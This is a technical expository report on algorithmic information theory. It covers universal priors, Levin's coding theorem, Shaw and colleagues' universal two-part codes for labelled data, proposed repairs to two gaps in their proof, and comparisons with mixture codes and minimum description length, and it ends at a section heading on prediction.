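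Sterkenburg also showed that the coin need not be fair. Any computable source of random bits will do, as long as no single infinite sequence has positive probability. A coin that shows 1 with probability 0.7 leads to the same set of priors as a fair one, although a given prior requires a different machine. This weakens two familiar arguments for the universal prior that go back to Solomonoff. One appeals to indifference, since programs of equal length are equally probable. The other appeals to Occam's razor, since shorter programs are more probable. With the biased coin, the program 111 has probability 0.343 and the shorter program 00 only 0.09, yet the set of priors is the same, so any privileged role for simplicity can't come from the fair coin.

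These constructions do not produce every dominating semimeasure. Every universal machine has programs that run another program until it has printed n bits and then stop, so some probability is lost after every string. Wood and colleagues calculate that for a string of n bits the lost share is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). We can modify any dominating prior on sequences by assigning probability 1 to the empty string and 1/2 to each of the strings 0 and 1, and halving the probability of every longer string. The result still dominates everything that the original did, with code lengths at most one bit longer. But it loses no probability before the first bit, so no universal machine produces it. The difference is harmless for code lengths because the guarantee uses only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of the priors that universal machines produce helps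 with prediction.

### From all programs to the shortest one

Let m be a universal prior on finite strings. The coding theorem, which Vitányi attributes to Levin, states that

−log₂ m(x) =⁺ K(x).

One direction has a short proof. The weights 2^(−K(x)) form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, for the reasons given above, so m dominates them. Hence −log₂ m(x) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant.

For the other direction, we need a program for x of about −log₂ m(x) bits. If m were computable, the construction behind Kraft's inequality would give us a suitable codeword. But we can only approximate m from below, so we must assign codewords before we know its exact values.

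The solution is to give x a better codeword each time its estimate reaches a higher power of 1/2. As in the proof of Kraft's inequality, codewords correspond to intervals between 0 and 1. When the estimate for x reaches 2^(−k), we reserve an unused interval of length 2^(−k−1) for x. If the estimate jumps past several powers at once, we use only the highest. Suppose the estimates for x are 0.01, 0.03, 0.11 and finally 0.13. The highest powers they reach are 1/128, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/8, so x gets intervals of length 1/256, 1/128, 1/32 and 1/16. These add up to about 0.105, which is less than 0.13. In general, different powers of 1/2 add up to at most twice the largest. The intervals for x are half as long as the powers it reaches, so together they take up no more than m(x), and there is room for the intervals of all strings.

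The last interval that x receives has length at least m(x)/4. Its ends may not line up with those of a codeword's interval, but it always contains a codeword's interval at least half as long. So x gets a codeword of at most −log₂ m(x) + 3 bits. In the example, the last interval has length 1/16, so the codeword has at most 5 bits. A prefix machine can decode the codeword by repeating the procedure until it reaches the interval that contains the codeword's interval. By the invariance theorem, the reference machine needs at most a constant number of bits more than that machine, which completes the proof.

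Q(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x, and the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). The theorem, applied to Q, implies that the whole sum is at most a constant times this one term. Gács points out that this was not obvious, because a string might have been probable only because many long programs print it. Suppose 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits each print x. Together they have a weight of 2^(−100), so x must also have a program of about 100 bits. For the same reason, no string has more than a fixed number of shortest programs. A code that uses only the shortest program for x is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than a code based on Q(x).

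The theorem also applies to the weights in a mixture, because weights on the positions 1, 2, 3, … are themselves a semimeasure. The weights 2^(−K(j)) therefore dominate all other lower semicomputable weights. Lang calls them optimal in this sense in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. Sterkenburg considers such optimality meaningless, because every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that dominate all others. Lang's discussion contains a small example of such rewriting. If ν is the average of ν₀ and ν₁, then weighting all three by 1/3 gives the same probabilities as weighting ν₀ and ν₁ by 1/2 each and leaving out ν.

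In the same way, the mixture with weights 2^(−K(j)) is itself on the list, say at position k. Any other universal mixture gives position k a positive weight, and we can redistribute part of that weight among the components of the mixture at k without changing any of the resulting probabilities. So even the wasteful weights 2^(−j) do better than they seem to, with an excess of at most k + K(1,000,000) bits against rival number 1,000,000, although k may be enormous.

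Sometimes the sender and the receiver share information y in advance, such as the inputs in a prediction task. The relevant complexity is then K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also has y. The coding theorem holds for this complexity if we build the conditional prior directly. We list all lower semicomputable functions of x and y whose sum over x is at most one for each y, and take their weighted sum as before. The more obvious conditional prior is the joint probability of x and y divided by the total probability of y. Vitányi proves that the theorem fails for this quotient, with an error that can grow as the logarithm of the length of y.

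The theorem fails for beginnings of infinite sequences, and Lang argues that it probably fails for functions too. The proof relies on estimates of m(x) that rise whenever another program is found to print x. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a program computes a given function, because that would require checking infinitely many inputs. The many programs for a function may therefore have a far greater total weight than the shortest one.

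### What dominance does not imply

Dominance limits how far a universal prior can fall below another prior, but the universal prior may exceed the other by any factor, so the two need not be close. For example, a fair coin gives a run of a million zeros the probability 2^(−1,000,000). If a 100-bit program prints that run, the universal prior gives it a probability of about 2^(−100). A universal prior may also rank strings differently from a prior it dominates. The dominated prior may assign x a thousand times the probability of y, while the universal prior assigns y the higher probability.

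The universal prior m and a rival prior P tend to agree on data drawn from P. Gács notes that, for x drawn at random from P, the expected value of m(x)/P(x) is the sum of m(x) over the strings P can produce, which is at most one. The ratio therefore exceeds 1,024 in fewer than one draw in a thousand. If P has a program of 100 bits, in more than 99.9 per cent of draws the universal codelength is at most 10 bits shorter than the codelength under P and at most 100 bits plus a constant longer.

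A large ratio is a reason to doubt that the data came from P. Gács gives Levin's example of a ruling party whose share of the vote always begins 0.99, with the next digit matching a digit of π in every second election. If the elections are fair, each of those next digits should be close to uniformly random, and encoding 300 of them takes about 997 bits. A program that computes the digits of π needs only the other 150 as input, so the code length under the universal prior is about 498 bits plus a constant, even if no one suspected π beforehand.

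Dominance gives no bound against rivals outside the class. For example, the diagonal argument constructs a sequence against the universal prior, and one rival outside the class predicts that sequence with certainty. This rival encodes the first million bits in zero bits, while the universal prior uses at least a million. No program prints the whole sequence, but some program prints its first million bits, so a rival inside the class can predict those bits with certainty. Longer beginnings require rivals with ever longer programs, so no single constant bounds the universal prior's extra code length against all of them.

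## What is a universal two-part code, and why does one exist?

The universal prior m encodes a string without naming any hypothesis about it. A learner who wants a single hypothesis, such as one trained network, needs a comparable guarantee for two-part codes. Shaw and colleagues prove one in their paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. As before, X is the list of inputs that Alice and Bob share, and Y is the list of labels that Alice sends.

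### The definition

A two-part code M, in their sense, has three components:

- a countable set of hypotheses, such as programs or settings of a network's weights
- a mapping m_M from each hypothesis h to a function m_M(h) that predicts labels
- a prior α_M on the hypotheses, which must be a lower semicomputable semimeasure

The function takes one input and returns a score for each possible label. To turn scores into probabilities, we raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. If a spam filter gives a message a score of 3 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam", the probability of "spam" is about 0.95. Encoding the label then takes 0.07 bits if the message is spam and 4.4 bits if it isn't. The function handles each input separately, so the number of bits for the whole list is the sum of the bits for each label. Scores must be rational numbers, which a program can print exactly. Shaw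 and colleagues consider this a small restriction, because real networks have finite precision anyway.

The codelength of the labels with hypothesis h is

L_M(Y | X; h) = −log₂ α_M(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; m_M(h)),

and L*_M(Y | X) is the smallest value that any hypothesis achieves. This minimum exists even when there are infinitely many hypotheses. If some hypothesis has a total of 500 bits, any better one must have a prior weight above 2^(−500), and fewer than 2^500 hypotheses can have that much weight.

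M is universal if, for every other two-part code N, there is a constant c such that

L*_M(Y | X) ≤ L*_N(Y | X) + c for all X and Y.

The constant may depend on N, but not on the labels or on how many there are. Most codes do not meet this requirement. Suppose a code's only hypotheses are coins, which ignore the inputs. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and each label records whether the number is odd, encoding the labels with the best coin takes a million bits. A rival code that includes the rule "odd or even" uses some bits to state the rule once and almost none for each label. The gap grows with the length of the list, so no constant bounds it.

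### How the proof works

The proof compares codes function by function. Several hypotheses may compute the same function f, and they all give the labels the same probability, so only the cheapest of them can matter. If L_M(f) is the cost −log₂ α_M(h) of the cheapest hypothesis for f, then

L*_M(Y | X) = min over f of [L_M(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)].

We then need to know how cheaply a code can describe functions. Shaw and colleagues show that no code does so more than a constant better than Kolmogorov complexity:

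K(f) ≤ L_M(f) + c_M for every f.

For each function, Shaw and colleagues keep only the largest prior weight among the hypotheses that represent it. These weights sum to at most one because they belong to different hypotheses and the whole prior sums to at most one. Shaw and colleagues then treat the weights as a lower semicomputable semimeasure on functions and apply the coding theorem, which gives a program of about L bits for a function with weight 2^(−L).

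The following code U achieves this limit. Its hypotheses are programs for the reference machine, U maps each program to the function it computes, and a program of l bits has weight 2^(−l). The hypothesis for f with the largest weight is then the shortest program that computes f, so L_U(f) = K(f).

Now take any rival M and any data, and let f be the function that M's minimiser computes. U can use f too, and the labels cost the same once both codes have settled on f. Therefore

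L*_U(Y | X) ≤ K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) ≤ L_M(f) + c_M − log₂ p(Y | X; f) = L*_M(Y | X) + c_M.

For example, suppose M uses 300 bits to name f and 5,000 to encode the labels, and c_M is 200. Then the minimum total length under U is at most 5,500 bits. A different function may give a shorter total under U.

Since L_U(f) = K(f), the minimum under U is

C(Y | X) = min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)].

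Any other universal code is within an additive constant of U, so its minimum also equals C(Y | X) up to an additive constant. No two-part code can be shorter than this value by more than a constant.

### One short description per function

The proof uses only the hypothesis with the shortest code for each function, and Shaw and colleagues point out that this matters for neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 10 different units has 3,628,800 orderings, and a layer of 1,000 has about 2^8,529. A prior that divides its probability equally among the orderings of the larger layer adds about 8,529 bits to the code length without changing the predictions. A universal code can avoid these extra bits by favouring one ordering and giving all the others longer codes.

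So a two-part code is universal if, for every computable function f, some setting of the weights that computes f has a description at most a constant longer than K(f). The designer doesn't have to find the best compression of every setting.

The drawback is that the codelength of a particular network may reveal little about the complexity of its function. Two networks that make identical predictions may have codelengths of 1,000 and 1,000,000 bits. Shaw and colleagues therefore warn that a universal code may not be useful for choosing among finished models that were not trained to minimise that codelength.

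### The mapping must be computable

The published proof has two gaps. The paper's public record lists three versions, the latest from 2 March 2026, and no correction, so the checks and repairs below are original to this report.

The inequality K(f) ≤ L_M(f) + c_M requires both a computable prior and a computable mapping from hypotheses to functions. Suppose a rival R has the numbers 0, 1, 2, … as its hypotheses, and its prior gives n the weight 2^(−n−1). The weights are easy to compute and add up to one, and hypothesis n has a code length of n + 1 bits. Let R map each n to a finite table of labels with complexity greater than 2^n. Such a table exists for every n because there are infinitely many tables but only finitely many programs of up to 2^n bits.

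Each table is a computable function, since a program can contain the whole table. But R encodes the table for n = 20 in 21 bits, while the shortest program for that table has more than a million bits. This difference grows with n, so no constant c_R can bound it. No program can compute R's mapping from codewords to tables, because such a program, together with n, would be a short description of table n, which has none.

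Without a condition on the mapping, the theorem fails along with the inequality. Take any two-part code M and a list of 2^n different inputs, each with two possible labels. By the counting argument behind Kraft's inequality, M needs at least 2^n bits for at least one way of labelling the list. A rival code can map its hypothesis n to a table that predicts this labelling with near certainty, using about n + 1 bits in total. For n = 20, M needs over a million bits and the rival code about 21. The same construction works against every M, so no two-part code is universal if the definition allows arbitrary mappings.

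Alice and Bob could not use such a rival anyway, because Bob would need an infinite collection of tables that no program can generate. We can rule out such rivals by requiring a single program that computes m_M(h)(x) from a hypothesis h and an input x. Neural networks satisfy this requirement, since a program can run the network with the given weights on the given input.

If the mapping m_M is computable, we can prove the inequality without assigning weights to functions. Hypotheses are finite objects, so we can write them as strings and apply the coding theorem to the prior α_M. The theorem gives a program that prints h and has length at most −log₂ α_M(h) bits plus a constant. Combining this program with a fixed one that computes m_M(h)(x) from h and x gives a program for the function f = m_M(h). If h is the hypothesis for f with the highest prior probability, the combined program's length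 is at most L_M(f) plus a constant. This constant is roughly the length of a program that approximates M's prior and computes its mapping.

This route also avoids the obstacle to a coding theorem for functions, which is that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program computes a given function. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that for the same reason the complexity of a function cannot be approximated. He also considers the length of the shortest program that provably computes the function, which is more tractable because a program can list all proofs.

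Shaw and colleagues describe the coding theorem for functions as a direct analogue of the theorem for strings. Levin conjectured an analogue for monotone machines too, according to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, but Gács disproved the conjecture. The repaired argument needs the theorem only for strings.

### Programs that run forever on some inputs

The other gap is in the prior of U. Shaw and colleagues give the weight 2^(−l) to programs that halt with a valid output on every input, and zero to all others. They describe this prior as lower semicomputable, which is correct if there are finitely many inputs, because we can run a program on all of them and raise its estimated weight from zero once it has halted on each.

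If the inputs are texts of any length, there are infinitely many, so they can never all be checked and the estimate can never safely be raised. No other method works either. If the prior were lower semicomputable, a program could list every program with positive weight. The list would consist of programs for all the computable functions defined on every input, which is impossible by the diagonal argument. A limit on running time would solve the problem, because in t steps a program can read at most the first t symbols of a text, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

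Without such a limit, we can choose one fixed input x₀, such as the empty text, and give the weight 2^(−l) to every program of l bits that halts on x₀. This prior is lower semicomputable because the estimate for each program starts at zero and rises to 2^(−l) if the program halts on x₀. The programs that halt on x₀ form a prefix code, so their weights add up to at most one. Every program that halts on all inputs also halts on x₀, so it keeps its earlier weight. The shortest hypothesis for f therefore still takes K(f) bits.

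The new prior also gives weight to programs that halt on x₀ but run forever on some other input. These programs do not compute a function on all inputs, so we leave them out of the minimum and count their weight as missing probability. No algorithm can identify all of them, but the theorem concerns only the value of the minimum, not how to find it.

If Alice could send any program that halts on the inputs in her own list, a universal code would still exist, but its minimum could be far below C(Y | X). Some programs label certain inputs and run forever on the rest, and no computable function extends their labelling to all inputs. We can choose longer and longer lists of inputs on which such a program halts. If it predicts the labels with rapidly growing confidence, its total codelength stays below a fixed number of bits. Any computable function defined on every input will keep making errors,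 so the best total for such functions grows without limit. To keep C as the bound, we must exclude programs that don't halt on every input, even when they work on all the data at hand.

### Ideal minimum description length

The sum in C(Y | X) belongs to an older line of work that replaces statisticians' hand-chosen codes with Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi and Li trace one version to a talk Kolmogorov gave in Tallinn in 1973. In that version, a hypothesis is a finite set H that contains the data. Describing the set takes K(H) bits, and picking out the data takes log₂ |H| bits, where |H| is the size of the set. For the 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, H can be the set of all sequences of that length with exactly 700 heads. If Bob knows the number of tosses, giving the number of heads takes about 10 bits and picking out the sequence takes another 876. The total of 886 bits is close to the 884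 bits that the nine-coin code uses under a uniform prior.

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, analysed the two-part sum statistically. They assumed a true distribution p and defined an index of resolvability for a sample of size n. The introduction misprinted the formula, and Barron and Cover's *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (1991) gives it as

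R_n(p) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)].

Here L(q) is the number of bits needed to describe a candidate distribution q. The relative entropy D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per observation when we encode data from p with a code for q.

The skewed prior on coins shows how the index works. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.7. The 0.6 coin wastes about 0.031 bits per toss but takes 3 bits to name, so at 1,000 tosses its value is 0.034. The 0.7 coin wastes nothing but takes 50 bits to name, so its value is 0.050. At 10,000 tosses the 0.7 coin has the smaller value, 0.005 compared with about 0.031 for the 0.6 coin. Barron and Cover proved that the index bounds both the excess total description length and the rate at which the estimated distribution converges to the true one. Shaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a true distribution. It compares codelengths on each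 dataset separately, so it also covers data that no hypothesis describes well.

Vitányi and Li define ideal minimum description length with Kolmogorov complexity in both parts, so that the learner minimises

K(H) + K(D | H).

They compare this with K(H) − log₂ P(D | H), which has the same form as C(Y | X). The two may differ greatly. If H is a fair coin and D is a run of a million heads, then −log₂ P(D | H) is a million bits. But K(D | H) is about 29 bits plus a constant, because a short program can print a million heads without using H.

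This freedom can make the choice of hypothesis unreliable. In another of their examples, the data are a run of n zeros, and the hypotheses are a fair coin and a biased coin under which the run takes almost no bits to encode. Both coins are simple. The sum with the log-probability is about n bits smaller for the biased coin. With K(D | H), both hypotheses need about log₂ n bits plus a smaller term, so the learner has no reason to prefer the biased coin. A hypothesis with no content and one that simply contains the data can both reach the minimum.

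Vitányi and Li prove that if the data are typical of the hypothesis, the two measures of the data, −log₂ P(D | H) and K(D | H), differ by at most the complexity of the distribution that H defines. Data are typical when no computable test singles them out as exceptional. A run of heads is not typical of a fair coin, so the result doesn't apply to it. Under a universal prior, the code length of the hypothesis is K(H) up to a constant, so any large disagreement must come from the data term.

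These earlier treatments also supply the condition that the mapping needs. Vitányi and Li start from models that a program can list, which excludes the rival with incompressible tables. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise states the principle for computable distributions, selecting the P that minimises K(P) − log₂ P(x). Because K(P) is the complexity of the distribution itself, no separate mapping from hypotheses is needed. However, Hu allows logarithmic errors in most of the inequalities, while a universal two-part code requires the error to be bounded by a constant.

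### Other codes called universal

Coding theorists use "universal" in at least two other ways, and Shaw and colleagues distinguish their own sense from both.

A universal code for whole numbers, such as an Elias code, compares well with any prefix code designed for a distribution in which larger numbers are never more probable than smaller ones. In such a distribution, the number k has a probability of at most 1/k, because the k − 1 numbers before it are at least as probable. Its ideal codelength is therefore at least log₂ k bits, so a code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for k needs at most twice the ideal length plus one bit. This guarantee is useful, but the excess grows with k.

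In the literature on minimum description length, a code is universal relative to a set of candidate codes. Grünwald uses the term for a code that compresses every sequence nearly as well as the candidate that turns out best for that sequence. The two-part code is his first example. With the nine coins and a uniform prior, its excess length is the 3 bits or so needed to identify the coin. For larger sets of candidates, the permitted excess typically grows with the logarithm of the sample size or of the number of candidates.

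Such a code may still compress data poorly when none of its candidates fits well. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a two-part code that first gives the number of zeros in a string and then identifies the string among all strings of the same length with that many zeros. It compresses any long string in which zeros are much more or less frequent than ones. Like Laplace's rule, however, it cannot compress 010101…, because zeros and ones are equally frequent and the code cannot use their order.

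*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* contrasts this with the code that assigns each string its shortest program. That code is at most a constant longer than any computable prefix code, so it can exploit any computable regularity, including the order of the bits. *Meaningful Information* reads the shortest program as a two-part code whose second part can be any program. In Shaw and colleagues' code, the second part must encode the labels using the label probabilities that the chosen function gives for each input separately. Their guarantee compares U only with other codes of this form, not with codes that average over hypotheses or exploit patterns across the whole list of labels.

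## Is the minimiser optimal for every dataset?

Shaw and colleagues summarise their theory by stating that a minimiser "achieves optimal compression, for any dataset, up to an additive constant". This holds when the rival two-part code is chosen before the dataset. If the code is chosen afterwards, and equal inputs have equal labels, some two-part code describes the dataset in about one bit, which can be much shorter than the minimiser's description.

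### One constant for each rival

The theorem's inequality, L*_U(Y | X) ≤ L*_M(Y | X) + c, involves four choices in a fixed order. Each may depend on the choices before it, but not on those after it. U is chosen first, so the same U must satisfy the inequality for every rival M. The constant c is chosen after M, so it can differ between rivals. The dataset is chosen last, so c may not depend on it.

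Now suppose we design the rival after seeing the dataset. Alice labels a million different inputs by tossing a fair coin for each, which produces a dataset D. We then design a rival R whose first hypothesis is a table of exactly these labels. R gives the table a weight of 1/2 and keeps all the hypotheses of U at half their original weights. The table predicts every label in D with near certainty, so R describes D in just over one bit, while U almost certainly needs close to a million.

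This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant c for R is about a million bits. It is roughly the length of a program that computes R's prior and mapping. That program has to contain the table, and a million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program. The inequality therefore guarantees only that U needs at most about a million bits on D, which Alice could have achieved by sending the labels as they are.

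No single constant limits how many more bits U needs than a rival, across all rivals. For a proposed limit of 1,000 bits, we can take 2,000 different inputs and find a labelling for which U needs at least 2,000 bits. A rival with that labelling built in needs about one bit, so the difference is almost twice the proposed limit.

The constant c limits how many bits another code can save over U, however large the dataset grows. R encodes D in about a million fewer bits than U does, and if Alice adds a billion more labels, the saving still can't exceed c. On every other dataset, R uses at most one bit more than U, so R is universal too. Two universal codes can therefore differ by a million bits on a single dataset.

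For one finite dataset, the inequality has almost no content, because we can set c to the number of bits by which the code exceeds a given rival. For a billion datasets, we can set c to the largest such difference. Even the code whose only hypotheses are coins that ignore the inputs satisfies the inequality on any finite collection of datasets. It fails to be universal only because no single c works for all datasets. So no finite set of measured codelengths can show whether a code is universal.

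Collecting more data doesn't always make the constant unimportant either. Shaw and colleagues note that it becomes negligible only as the complexity of the dataset increases. If c is 200 bits, it is about 0.02 per cent of the 881,000 or so bits needed for a million tosses of the 0.7 coin. But if the labels record whether each number is odd, one short program predicts them all. The total may stay near 300 bits however long the list becomes, and a rival could still be two thirds shorter. The excess per label shrinks to zero in both cases, but the excess becomes a negligible share of the message only for the coin tosses.

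### Most data have no short code

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to label 20 different inputs with two possible labels each, and sending the labels as they are takes 20 bits. To save 10 bits or more on a labelling, a code has to describe it in at most 10 bits, which adds at least 1/1,024 to Kraft's sum. The sum can't exceed one, so at most 1,024 labellings can have descriptions that short. Exactly 1,024 would use up the whole sum and leave no codewords for the other labellings. So a code that can describe every labelling saves 10 bits or more on fewer than one in 1,024 of them.

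The same calculation shows that, for lists of any length, fewer than one labelling in 2^k can be shortened by k bits or more. It also covers two-part codes, even though they choose the best hypothesis after seeing the labels. For a given labelling, 2^(−L*) is the largest of the products α(h) · p(Y | X; h), so it is at most their sum over all hypotheses. Adding these sums over all labellings gives the total weight of the prior, which is at most one.

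If Alice labels n inputs by tossing a fair coin, U needs at most n bits plus the length of a program for the fair coin. Any rival chosen beforehand needs more than n − 10 bits with probability above 1,023/1,024. U's guarantee holds, but a similar one holds for the code that sends the labels unchanged. These codes are about equally good because there is nothing to compress. Gács's bound on data drawn from a computable distribution sets a similar limit for other random sources, such as the 0.7 coin.

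Real labels are rarely random. Whether a message is spam, for example, depends on its text, and a code can use that dependence. The counting argument shows that compressible datasets are rare among all possible datasets, but it treats all labellings as equally likely, so it doesn't show that real datasets are incompressible. A universal code can therefore save many bits only if the data contain a regularity, and the theorem doesn't require one.

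### Optimal among codes of the same form

All the codes that the theorem compares predict each label from its own input, and this restriction can be costly. Suppose 1,000 inputs are identical and their labels alternate: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A function returns the same scores whenever it receives the same input, so it gives the label 1 the same probability p every time. It therefore gives the whole list the probability

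p^500 · (1 − p)^500.

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this is at most 2^(−1000). Every function therefore needs at least 1,000 bits for the labels, and the fair coin needs exactly 1,000. Alice also has to name the function.

A mixture of such functions also needs at least 1,000 bits, because it averages numbers that are all at most 2^(−1000). If it weights all values of p equally, it needs about 1,005, the same as Laplace's rule. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) shows that this mixture has the same length as a code that first gives the number of 1s and then picks out the sequence. The number of 1s takes about 10 bits and the sequence about 995. The 995 bits alone would be enough if Bob already knew that exactly half the labels were 1s, but a function that handles one input at a time can't use that fact.

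Bob has the inputs and can count them, so Alice only has to send a short program that prints the labels by alternating 0 and 1 until the inputs run out. Its length is the same for 1,000 labels as for a million. Shaw and colleagues point out that K(Y | X) involves no assumption that the predictions are independent. In this example, the difference between their minimum and K(Y | X) grows by one bit with every label, so no constant bounds it.

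No rival code can have this dataset's labels built in, because no function can give different labels to identical inputs. Every two-part code needs at least 1,000 bits, and U needs only 1,000 plus the length of a program for the fair coin. On this dataset, U's code is therefore longer than any other two-part code by at most a constant, the length of that program, but it is still far longer than a very simple program.

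Numbering the inputs removes most of this loss. If they are the numbers from 1 to n, a function can store the whole list of labels as a table. Suppose the shortest program that prints the labels from the inputs has K(Y | X) bits. We can combine it with a program for n and a fixed routine that looks up the label for any given number. The result is a function that predicts all the labels with near certainty, so

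C(Y | X) ≤ K(Y | X) + K(n) + c.

For a million labels, K(n) is at most about 29 bits plus a constant. The table can use patterns that run from one label to the next, even though the function handles each input separately. So when each input shows its position, the best two-part code is almost as short as the best code of any kind, and the minimiser may be a table that is useless for input n + 1.

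The restriction to separate predictions also adds little to the description length when the labels are independent draws. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) cites a theorem by Vovk about coins whose bias a program can compute. With high probability, the shortest two-part description of the tosses that uses a coin as its hypothesis is at most a constant longer than their algorithmic complexity. Alternating labels are an exception to this result, because a fair coin almost never produces them.

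### What a mixture code saves

A mixture code with the same hypotheses and the same prior is never longer than the two-part code. Its length is

L_mix(Y | X) = −log₂ [the sum over all h of α(h) · p(Y | X; h)].

The minimiser supplies one term of this sum, so, as in the proof of dominance, the negative logarithm of the sum is at most the minimiser's codelength, with no constant needed. Grünwald concludes that the mixture is in general preferable as a code. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that researchers, following Grünwald, call the use of two-part codes crude minimum description length and the use of mixtures refined minimum description length.

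We can also calculate exactly how much shorter the mixture is. Dividing the minimiser's term by the whole sum gives the posterior probability of the minimiser, by Bayes's rule. Hence

L*(Y | X) − L_mix(Y | X) = −log₂ (posterior probability of the minimiser).

If 1,024 hypotheses have equal weights and predict the data equally well, and no others matter, each has a posterior probability of 1/1,024. The two-part code then needs 10 bits more than the mixture. Alice uses these bits to name one of the 1,024, although any of them would have worked equally well.

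With the nine coins and a uniform prior, the difference soon disappears. The table assumes that 70 per cent of the tosses are heads:

| Tosses | Two-part code | Mixture code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.98 bits | 10.21 bits | 1.77 bits |
| 100 | 91.30 bits | 91.07 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 1,000 | 884.46 bits | 884.46 bits | less than 0.000001 bits |

After 10 tosses, the 0.7 coin has a posterior probability of only 29 per cent, because several other coins fit almost as well. After 1,000 tosses, it has nearly all the probability. More data don't always concentrate the probability on one coin. If the only hypotheses are the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, and exactly half the tosses are heads, the two coins stay tied and the difference stays at one bit.

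For neural networks the difference can be large, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The mixture adds up the prior probabilities of all these settings, so it avoids the 8,529 bits that the two-part code uses to specify one ordering of 1,000 units under a uniform prior.

Numerical parameters cause a similar loss even when each setting computes a different function. Suppose a parameter can take any value in a range, and the likelihood of the data is a bell-shaped curve around the best value, with standard deviation σ. A two-part code can name only a countable set of values, so it uses a grid with spacing δ. Halving the spacing adds one bit to the name of each grid point. A wider spacing puts the nearest grid point further from the best value, which adds about 0.06 · (δ/σ)² bits to the data on average. The total is smallest when δ is √12 · σ, or about 3.5σ. At that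 spacing, the two-part code exceeds the mixture over the whole range by an average of

½ log₂(πe/6) ≈ 0.25 bits.

For 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, σ is about 0.0145, so the best grid has a spacing of 0.05 and contains about 20 coins. The two-part code then averages 886.3 bits, while the mixture over all biases uses 886.1.

If the data constrain each parameter separately, the loss is a quarter of a bit per parameter, or about 250,000 bits for a million parameters. A grid that is too fine loses much more, about 4.6 bits per parameter at a spacing of σ/10, because Alice specifies digits that hardly affect the fit. The mixture avoids this loss, but it provides no single hypothesis. Summing over all the settings of a large network is also infeasible, so practical methods approximate the sum with variational codes.

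### When the prior is universal

For finite strings, a universal prior that weights programs by length prevents many long descriptions from outweighing a short one. By the coding theorem, the shortest program for a string is at most a constant longer than the codelength given by the total weight of all its programs.

No such constant exists for beginnings of infinite sequences, where −log₂ M(x), which takes account of all programs whose output begins with x, is compared with the length of the shortest such program. Gács disproved Levin's conjecture in 1983 with a result that *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) states as follows: for every constant c, there are infinitely many strings x for which the length of the shortest program exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at least c bits.

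The proof for finite strings gives each string its own intervals. This doesn't work for beginnings, because any program whose output begins with 010 also counts as a program for 01 and for 0. The weights of the strings of each length can add up to nearly one, so there isn't room for separate intervals for every length. The intervals for a string have to lie inside those for its beginnings, and the program that builds them has to place them before the final weights are known.

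The difference is unbounded but small compared with the codelength. Hutter cites a result from Zvonkin and Levin's survey that the difference is at most twice the logarithm of the length of the shortest program, plus a constant. If that program has 1,000 bits, the difference is at most about 20 bits plus the constant. Levin also proved that on any sequence that is random with respect to a computable measure, the difference stays below a bound that depends on the sequence but not on how much of it we have seen. If the sequence has infinitely many possible symbols, the difference can grow as the logarithm of the sequence's length. Work on the size of the difference continued, for example in Day's *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009).

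Gács's theorem concerns programs that print a sequence, whereas the hypotheses of Shaw and colleagues assign probabilities to labels. They prove that

K(Y | X) ≤⁺ C_mix(Y | X) ≤⁺ C(Y | X),

where C_mix is the codelength of a mixture that gives each function f the weight 2^(−K(f)). They expect the differences to be small under reasonable conditions. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to n, the earlier bound for tables confirms this. C(Y | X) then exceeds K(Y | X) by at most K(n) plus a constant, and C_mix lies between them, again up to a constant.

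However, no constant bounds the difference between C and C_mix for all datasets. Datasets with identical inputs prove this, because every function then acts as a coin with a fixed bias. 4^l tosses determine the bias to about l binary digits, which distinguishes about 2^l biases. Ignoring constant factors, a function that specifies its bias to j digits has a weight of at least 2^(−j)/j². For each j ≥ l, about 2^(j−l) of these functions fit the data nearly as well as the best one, so their total weight is 2^(−l)/j². The mixture sums these weights over all j ≥ l, which gives about 2^(−l)/l.

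Suppose the two-part code never needed more than g bits beyond the mixture. For each of the 2^l biases, there would have to be a single function with a weight of at least about 2^(−l−g)/l, and together these functions would weigh 2^(−g)/l. Now let l be 10, 20, 30 and so on. The number of functions required grows about a thousandfold at each step, so almost all of them are new each time. Their total weight is at least about

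2^(−g) · (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + …),

which is infinite. But the weights of all functions add up to at most one, so no such g exists.

The universal two-part code is therefore not within a constant of every mixture code, so the theorem can't be extended to comparisons with mixtures. The two-part code loses bits here because Alice has to choose one precision for the bias and send it to Bob, whereas the mixture includes every precision. The loss in this example is small. For a million tosses, l = 10, and Alice can specify that precision in fewer than 7 bits plus a constant.

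## Does the hypothesis with the shortest code predict best?

The hypothesis with the shortest code can predict badly for a long time, even when the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. Alice writes her description after seeing the data, so she can use whichever hypothesis fits, while a forecaster has to commit before seeing the next observation. The theorem on universal two-part codes covers only the data that Alice encodes, so results about prediction need a further assumption about where the data come from. The usual assumption is that the data are drawn at random from a distribution μ that is one of the hypotheses and has prior weight w.

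### Two bounds on the total error

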